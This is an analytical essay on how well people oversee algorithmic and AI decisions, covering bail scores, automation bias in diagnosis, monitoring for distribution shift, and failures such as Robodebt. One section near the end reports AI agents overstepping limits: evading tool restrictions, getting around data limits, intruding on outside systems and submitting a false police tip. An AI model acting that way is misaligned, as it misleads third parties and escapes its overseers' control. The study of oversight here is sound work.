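In these studies, people did best when they had important facts that the machine lacked. Caseworkers knew what the caller had just said, whereas the bail judges mostly had a report that the score already took into account. But private information wasn't enough by itself. Hiring managers had it too, and those who relied on it most made worse choices.

Feedback may explain part of the difference between people who use such facts well and people who don't. Metaculus forecasters get a score on every question. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a violent crime, but never learns which detained defendants would have been harmless if released. A judge who learns only about mistaken releases will probably become too cautious. A court could test the effect of feedback by regularly sending half its judges figures on how the people they released against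 the score's advice had behaved, then comparing the two groups of judges.

Fear of blame can also affect whether people override an algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation are less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. If so, the recommendation changes decisions without giving judges any new information about the defendant.

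### Overrides that serve another goal

An override that looks like an error may serve a purpose the score doesn't account for. In Colorado, a child with no history of contact with the agency gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. Among the highest-scoring children, the agency had already investigated 30% in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. A team could pass over such a child while accepting that the risk was as high as the score indicated.

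This objection has less force in the bail study, because the law there tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether other aims could explain their result. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the score did, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate ones weren't generally giving up accuracy for fairness. Some aims are harder to check. If a judge releases a father because he would lose his job in jail, the misconduct figures include the risk but not the benefit to his family.

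Judges can also have goals that the score leaves out but that are no reason to jail someone, such as keeping their seats. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

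An agency could tell these cases apart by asking for the reason at each override and also measuring results against that reason. If a good reason keeps coming up, the agency can often build it into the system, for instance with a rule that sends every allegation of sexual abuse to an investigator whatever the score. The agency would still need people for reasons nobody had anticipated.

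## Why do experts miss machine errors, and what helps?

To overrule a machine for a good reason, an expert must first notice that it may be wrong. Experts often don't, sometimes in cases they would have got right alone. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It seems to have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### The job that automation leaves to people

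The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial processes. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave people the parts the designers couldn't work out how to automate. This mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Research before Bainbridge's had found that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that operators lose without practice, and they have to use those skills when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

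Doctors who review an AI's diagnoses have an easier job than plant operators in one way, because they have to make a decision on every case instead of just watching for long periods. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) still warn, in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, against relying on people's vigilance to keep AI safe in medicine.

### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

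*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

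The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course in AI, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it, although Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, takes the trial to show that training made no difference.

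Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might have lowered the scores just as much, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect. A trial with five groups could settle this.

| Group | Advice on the chosen cases | Source the doctors are told |
|---|---|---|
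| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Correct | AI |
| 3 | Wrong | AI |
| 4 | Correct, in the same words as group 2 | A senior colleague |
| 5 | Wrong, in the same words as group 3 | A senior colleague |

The effect specific to AI would be

(score of group 2 − score of group 3) − (score of group 4 − score of group 5)

If this were near zero, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Group 1 would also show how much of the 14-point gap was harm from the errors, which the original trial leaves open. The doctors with error-free advice probably scored higher than they would have alone, so part of the gap may be help that the other doctors missed.

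Even if wrong advice from a colleague does as much damage as wrong advice from an AI, a hospital has reason to worry more about the AI, because a fault in a widely used model can mislead everyone who consults it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask.

### Anchoring on the first answer

One likely reason people follow wrong advice is anchoring, in which the first answer they see pulls their judgement towards it. Experience doesn't reliably protect against this. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which altered listing prices influenced estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced doctors reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect software advice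 in 33% to 48% of cases.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, looked for the same effect where there is no single right answer. They asked 50 professional analysts, working with Anthropic's Claude Code agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme or end it. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for it.

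The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. By chance alone they would have done so 50% of the time, so the figure includes some choices they would have made anyway. Suppose the agent settled a share s of the decisions, and the analysts' own preferences, which match a coin flip half the time, settled the rest. Then

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.86

which makes s equal to 0.72. The agent's assigned preference settled nearly three-quarters of the decisions.

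Few analysts seem to have noticed the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that in 77% of the decisions the agent had stated its preference before the analyst took a position, so many analysts probably had no view of their own yet. When they did have one and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

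The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, and that effect could be due to chance. However, the agent's four preferences about method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The analysts may have been sensible to go along with the agent. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and according to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. But the analysts did not provide an independent opinion. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with their choices, yet another coin flip would often have led them to different ones.

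Unlike ordinary agents, this agent had instructions to favour one side, but ordinary agents also favour some options over others. Without such instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams using it might therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as strong confirmation, when most had simply accepted the same advice.

### Errors too rare to keep looking for

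Organisations mostly use AI systems that are already good at their task, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that this makes the remaining errors very hard to detect. Suppose a thorough check takes three minutes and always finds any error.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 50 hours |

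With the best of these systems, a reviewer could work for more than a week without finding an error. Checking would seem more like a waste of time with each check that found nothing, so even a conscientious reviewer would probably become less careful.

People also miss things more often when they are rare, even when looking for them. In laboratory experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. The same effect may have made radiologists more inclined to suspect cancer in an experiment with many cancers than in ordinary screening. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their cases, so doctors may miss a larger share of errors in practice, where most systems are wrong less often.

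### Nothing to check the answer against

The Pennsylvania child protection workers who resisted faulty risk scores had independent evidence about each family. A reviewer who sees only an AI's summary of a patient's file has no such evidence. The reviewer may notice if the summary contradicts itself, but would have to read the file to discover that it leaves out an allergy.

Ashoo divides checking an AI's medical answer into three steps. A doctor first confirms that the cited studies exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, then that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the other two amount to redoing the work. The AI's explanation is of limited use because it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

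Ashoo also reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians tried to spot false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They spotted 15.8% of the false statements, and did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Experienced doctors might spot more.

Time pressure makes all this worse, because a doctor who has two minutes for a case can't reread the studies. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice.

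Some doctors may also notice an error and accept it anyway. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that a doctor who disagrees with an AI is more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Helping doctors detect errors wouldn't remove this reason to defer to the AI.

### A machine that gets steadily worse

A reviewer may also have to notice that a previously reliable system has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, the researchers had written the recommendations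 so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. At the start, they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than participants who answered before seeing its recommendation. The question was yes-or-no and the AI was wrong in all of the last ten recordings, so these participants accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time.

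Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. This is a common proposal for preventing anchoring, but it showed no sign of improving their final answers. On the last ten recordings, this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be chance.

The group's first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but participants became less confident in them, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. That would be a natural mistake, since the procedure never showed them the right answers. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

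The experiment exaggerated the breakdown, since few medical systems fall from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. A real fault would probably be subtler, and doctors would have other information about the patient. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, which may have confused people as well as warned them.

It would be easier to detect the fault across many doctors than for one doctor to notice it. If a doctor alone is right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a yes-or-no question with probability

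A × (1 − H) + (1 − A) × H

A doctor who is right 80% of the time will disagree with an AI in 26% of cases if the AI is 90% accurate, and in 44% if it is 60% accurate. Over ten cases, disagreements would rise from about three to about four, which would easily pass for chance. Over a hospital's 1,000 cases, they would rise from 260 to 440, and a simple program would detect the change. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor disagreements this way. To count them properly, a hospital needs answers that doctors gave before seeing the AI's. Having some doctors answer first could therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

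### Losing the skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill after leaving the work to a machine. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 trials in which such software revealed more polyps. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when doctors who had begun using AI worked without it.

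Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

Deskilling could explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the centres. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Since the software usually increases detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors may also have been busier, because the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

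Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept their ability but got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit they might break quickly. A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to use AI and others to work without it, test all the doctors without AI, and retest them after several months away from it.

If doctors do lose the skill, patients are worse off only when the software is unavailable or makes a mistake that the doctor would once have caught. A hospital that keeps doctors as a check on the software depends on their ability to catch those mistakes.

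### Warning lights

The Lahore group that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice has since tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

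Qazi and colleagues call the reminder and the light "nudges", small prompts that steer people's attention. But the light also gave doctors new evidence, because its rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. Some of the gain may therefore have come from these extra opinions rather than from doctors thinking harder. The study could have tested whether the prompt alone has any effect by showing another group the same lights at random.

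The lights may also work less well outside the trial. Researchers had inserted the errors into the recommendations, and another model may spot such errors easily. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text are more likely to share it, in which case the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong answer. If the lights prove reliable, a hospital should also test whether software could use them to correct or withhold bad advice before any doctor sees it.

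### Explanations

Explanations don't always help people catch a machine's errors. In experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023) found that explanations did help on difficult mazes when they made the answer much easier to check.

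These results are compatible because some explanations are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze hits a wall, but a paragraph of plausible medical reasoning is about as hard to check as the diagnosis itself. A more useful explanation might point to the sentence in the patient's file that the diagnosis depends on, which the doctor can read in a few seconds.

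When a choice has no single right answer, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents either make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They tested neither proposal. The heart-sound result suggests that asking first may not be enough, although analysts choosing a method may behave differently from doctors listening to a heartbeat.

### Planted test cases

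A hospital could insert known errors among an AI's recommendations and count how many its reviewers catch. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends this to any executive who relies on human review. Airport security already does something similar, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

A hospital can plant errors to measure how well its review works without running a trial. If reviewers catch 24 out of 40, the hospital can estimate that they catch 60% of errors of that kind, give or take 15 percentage points. Without planted errors, it usually learns only about the real errors that someone caught. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the software must remove them before they can affect a patient.

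Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The closest experimental evidence comes from visual search. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports that after short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback, people missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. But the practice made people more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from other objects, so a reviewer trained this way might also reject more of the machine's correct answers. The experiments didn't involve checking an AI's work, and a trial with doctors would need to count both the machine errors they miss and the correct answers they reject.

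### Practice without the machine

Regular work without the machine is the obvious remedy for deskilling, and Bainbridge suggested both hands-on practice and simulators. This remedy has less trial evidence behind it than the warning lights do. The Polish colonoscopy study is somewhat discouraging, because doctors still did 47% of examinations without the software after it arrived. If deskilling caused the drop in detection, working without AI almost half the time didn't prevent it. But the drop may have had another cause, in which case the study provides little evidence about whether doctors need the practice.

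A trial could have some doctors practise on old cases without AI, getting immediate feedback, while others spend the same time on ordinary work, then test which group catches more of the machine's errors. The feedback may matter more than practising without AI, since doctors in ordinary practice often don't learn which adenomas they missed.

Another option is to give the machine the tiring part of the job. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, participants worried that AI would demand constant vigilance from clinicians, and preferred that it check clinicians' work for errors. Software can compare every scan with the doctor's report without fatigue. The doctor would still have to decide whether each warning was right, but would already have examined the scan and would have fewer cases to reconsider.

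## What goes wrong when people are removed from a running system?

Planted errors and practice sessions are worth paying for only while people still review a machine's output. Once a system has a good record, an organisation may want to save money by removing the reviewers, but the record covers only past cases. Without reviewers, the organisation needs another way to learn that new cases are going wrong, and some organisations have taken years to find out.

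### When the world changes

A model's test score tells us how well it would do on more cases of the kind it was tested on. Distribution shift breaks that link. If x stands for the facts about a case and y for its outcome, the probability of seeing the two together is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

and either factor can change. If P(x) changes, the mix of cases is different, but each kind of case turns out as before. If P(y | x) changes, the same facts come to mean something else.

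In an invented example, a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month. Its model has correctly learned that 30% of heart failure patients return within 30 days, compared with 20% of other patients.

| | Heart failure patients | Their true return rate | Other patients | Their true return rate | Returns the model predicts | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was trained | 200 | 30% | 800 | 20% | 220 | 220 |
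| A nearby heart ward closes | 500 | 30% | 500 | 20% | 250 | 250 |
| A new clinic treats heart failure | 200 | 15% | 800 | 20% | 220 | 190 |

When the ward closes, the model still estimates risk correctly for both groups, although nurses will see more high scores than they can handle. When the clinic opens, the model rates heart failure patients at twice their true risk. It ranks them above the other patients even though their risk is now lower, so the home care goes to the wrong people.

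A change in the mix of cases does more harm when the model has hardly seen the new kind of case before. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the system kept giving false alarms.

### What automatic monitoring can catch

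The easiest kind of monitoring compares this month's patients with those in the training data. It doesn't require knowing the patients' outcomes, so it can raise an alarm the same day. In the example, however, it would raise an alarm when the ward closed, even though the model was still right, and would miss the change when the clinic opened, because the patients looked the same as before.

A program can catch the second change only by comparing predictions with outcomes. The model would predict about 60 returns among the month's 200 heart failure patients, but only about 30 would return, a gap far too large to be chance. The hospital would know within two months, because it has to wait 30 days after the month's last discharges to see who returns. Retraining on the new records would then correct the model, even if nobody worked out that the clinic was the cause.

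Readmission is an easy case because the outcome is known soon. Staff in a breast screening programme wait up to two years to learn which cancers were missed, so a model retrained on those outcomes is already up to two years out of date.

Acting on a prediction can also distort the data used to retrain a model. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning, the model flags them all, and home care halves the risk. The records then show 20 returns. A model retrained on those records will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital offers home care only above 30%, the next 100 patients like them get none, and 40 of them return. This is the same mistake as in the asthma and pneumonia case, except that here the model's own predictions prompted the care that lowered the risk. Recording who received home care helps only if some similar patients went without it.

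Sometimes the records never include the true outcome. If software wrongly accuses someone of fraud, the case stays in the agency's records as fraud unless the person contests the finding. Retraining on those records would teach a model to repeat the accusation.

When outcomes aren't available, a model can still be monitored by checking whether other models agree with it. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a system that compares a model for detecting bleeding in the brain with five others and uses their level of agreement to judge how far to trust each result. The system can warn a radiologist immediately, but like the warning lights in the Lahore trial, it gives no warning when all the models make the same mistake.

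### Who watches after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of AI deployed in clinics and hospitals. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was running.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than the finding. A study may have had oversight arrangements it didn't mention, and doctors who use a tool every day may notice its mistakes without any formal arrangement. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives the conclusion some support, stating that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

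A hospital that later checked an AI device would often have little to compare the results with. Lunde (2026) found in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial. Only three of the devices had studies that measured patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that a hospital that notices a fault has no obvious way to tell others that use the same software.

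The missing oversight means that nobody could be relied on to notice if a tool got worse, but this evidence doesn't show how much harm results. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, argues that having clinicians review every message would exhaust them, while occasional unplanned checks would probably miss important failures. It favours using automated checks and clinicians' findings to correct each other. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) shows that continuous oversight of this kind is feasible. It describes a hospital agent running under technical monitoring and live feedback from the clinicians who use it.

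### Michigan, Australia and YouTube

Three organisations stopped having people check individual decisions and later had figures for at least some of the mistakes.

| | Michigan unemployment agency | Australia's Robodebt | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | October 2013 to 2015 | 2015 to November 2019 | From March 2020, for about six months |
| What people had done | Investigated mismatched records and judged whether a claimant had lied | Followed up mismatched incomes, if necessary by getting payslips from employers | Looked at most videos that software had flagged before removing them |
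| What replaced them | Rules that could find fraud, and set a penalty, with no human decision | A rule that spread a year's income evenly over the year | Classifiers that removed many more videos by themselves |
| Type of system | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Machine learning |
| Known damage | About 34,000 false findings of fraud | At least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people | About 161,000 wrongly removed videos in three months, counting only successful appeals |
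| How it came to light | Claimants' appeals and lawsuits, then a review by the state | Complaints, a court case, then a royal commission | YouTube had predicted it, and counted the appeals |

Of the three systems, only YouTube's used machine learning. The other two followed fixed rules. Those cases show what can happen when nobody checks an automated decision, but they give little evidence of how well a trained model would have done instead.

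In Michigan, the software sent a questionnaire when a claimant's records didn't match an employer's. The questionnaire often went to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software could find fraud and bill them for the money plus a penalty of four times the amount. The state then took wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

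Charette (2018), in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that, according to the state's later review, 85% of 40,195 fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. Human involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, although the cases that reached a person may have been different to begin with. An error rate of 44% also means the agency had problems that another reviewer wouldn't solve.

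Robodebt miscalculated welfare debts by averaging yearly income across fortnights. Australia pays benefits each fortnight based on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals. Suppose a student claims benefits for half the year while earning nothing, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over all 26 fortnights. Robodebt therefore treated the student as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which they had truthfully reported zero, and demanded benefits back unless they could produce old payslips.

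Any official who had followed up such a case would have seen the error. But some officials already knew about the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not fit the law. The government went ahead anyway and kept going through years of complaints. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports on a new Australian bill that would require human oversight of government algorithms and give people a right to a review. Oversight might well have exposed the faulty debts sooner, but somebody would still have had to act on the findings.

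In both cases, removing people also took away a limit on speed. The harm a faulty system does is roughly

decisions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone stops it

Before Robodebt, officials followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its height, the scheme handled about that many a week. With the same bad rule and the same share of mistakes, officials would have done about a fiftieth of the damage in the same time.

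The third factor was large because both agencies took silence as agreement, so they treated anyone who didn't understand the letter, or never saw it, as owing the money. No automatic monitor relying on the agencies' own records could have detected this, because the false debts looked like successes in those records.

When YouTube's reviewers went home because of the pandemic, the company knew it would have to either leave up more videos that broke its rules or remove more that didn't. It chose to remove more, warned uploaders, and generally didn't penalize them for videos that no person had reviewed.

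| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The software made more mistakes than the usual arrangement, but it is hard to say how many more. In the second quarter, users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and about half of the appealed removals were mistakes. The share of all removals that were mistakes could therefore be anywhere from 1.4%, if every wronged user appealed, to about half, if the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. It is probably much closer to 1.4%, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, though many people with good grounds don't appeal either. YouTube could have narrowed the range by having reviewers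 check a random sample of removals. It brought back more human review that autumn.

The appeal figures also don't measure the benefit of removing videos sooner. Some of the extra five million videos did break the rules, and would have stayed up longer if they had needed to wait for a reviewer.

### Who has to sign a refusal in Medicare's pilot

Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, is testing AI in deciding whether to pay for treatment, a decision that can hurt people in the same way as a false debt. Until now, its regional contractors have checked only a small percentage of claims before payment, according to a Senate record reproduced on congress.wiki (2026). The pilot, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to judge whether certain treatments meet Medicare's existing rules. Doctors can ask for approval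 in advance, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a licensed clinician must sign off before any formal denial. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, broadly confirms this. Before refusing a request, a company must have one of its clinicians or clinical reviewers examine it and confirm that it fails the criteria. The reviewer needs an appropriate licence, but the guide doesn't say it has to be a doctor's.

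The guide also says that companies may refuse requests that contain technical errors or lack information, but it doesn't repeat that a clinician must look at them. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* seems to close this gap, since it requires medical review for "every non-affirmation", the pilot's term for a refusal. One kind of denial can still happen without medical review. If a doctor treats a patient without asking first and doesn't send the records within 45 days, the regional contractor denies the claim.

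Only refusals need a clinician's confirmation. This makes sense if a wrong refusal, which may leave the patient without treatment, is worse than a wrong approval, which mostly costs money.

The reviewer's employer, however, earns a share of the money saved when a refusal stands, and nothing for an approval. CMS tries to offset this incentive by auditing decisions, cutting payments for inaccurate or late ones, paying only once per patient and treatment however often the doctor resubmits, and taking the money back if an appeal succeeds. Taking the money back depends on someone appealing, and YouTube's and Michigan's figures suggest that many people with a good case never do. Random audits don't depend on appeals, and they could also show whether the clinicians ever reverse the AI, which would help to distinguish a real review from a routine signature.

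### Claude and the police tip

Unlike Michigan's software, which could do only what its rules specified, an agent can take actions that nobody planned for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

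In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip suggesting it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

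Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and on October 7 or 8 told the police, who had not known about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

In cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such cases but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering material to share with the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth case in it, from January.

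Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Reading those 9.2 million at one a minute would have taken a person more than 75 working years. People can't read that many themselves, so they depend on software to find the incidents, and the software can search only the records people give it.

### What failure stories can prove

Such cases don't by themselves show that automated systems need people, because journalists, courts and royal commissions investigate disasters, not systems that work. They don't hold inquiries into an email filter that has sorted junk for ten years without incident, or into bank software that blocks stolen cards overnight.

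Suppose 1,000 agencies automate their benefit checks and 20 of them cause a scandal, while another 1,000 keep their officials and 40 cause one. Automation halved the risk in this example, but someone who collects stories about automation would find 20 disasters and hardly any successes, and might decide that people are indispensable. To learn that automation lowered the risk, they would need to know how many automated systems did no harm and how often the agencies that kept their officials went wrong.

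Individual cases are still useful for learning how a failure happened. Robodebt is good evidence that treating silence as agreement can hide an error for years. It is weaker evidence about the effect of removing people, because the government also adopted an unlawful averaging rule, made recipients find the proof and handled far more cases. An official told to apply that rule by hand would have produced the same false debts.

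The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how badly a system can fail with people still in it. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, and that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

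Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials handled these cases, and courts upheld the strict reading for years. Much of the harm was unrelated to the model, since the harsh treatment of parents began before the tax authority used it.

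The Dutch case shows that having an official look at each case isn't enough to prevent this kind of disaster. It can't show that human review is useless, because, like the others, it is a selected example.

### Taxis without drivers

Better evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities, because its records include the miles driven without a crash as well as the crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by these taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though this figure has a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare.

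The researchers work for Waymo, and the figures for human drivers are partly estimates, because drivers don't report every crash to the police. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re avoids part of this problem by counting insurance claims, which mostly come from people with no reason to protect the company. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

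The data are still too limited to compare deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving.

Judged by injuries, Waymo's cars do not appear to need a driver on the roads where they operate. Having a person watch the machine isn't obviously better than having no one. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee whose job was to monitor it was looking at a phone. But other companies have also removed the driver, so choosing Waymo as the example is also a form of selection. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about six metres.

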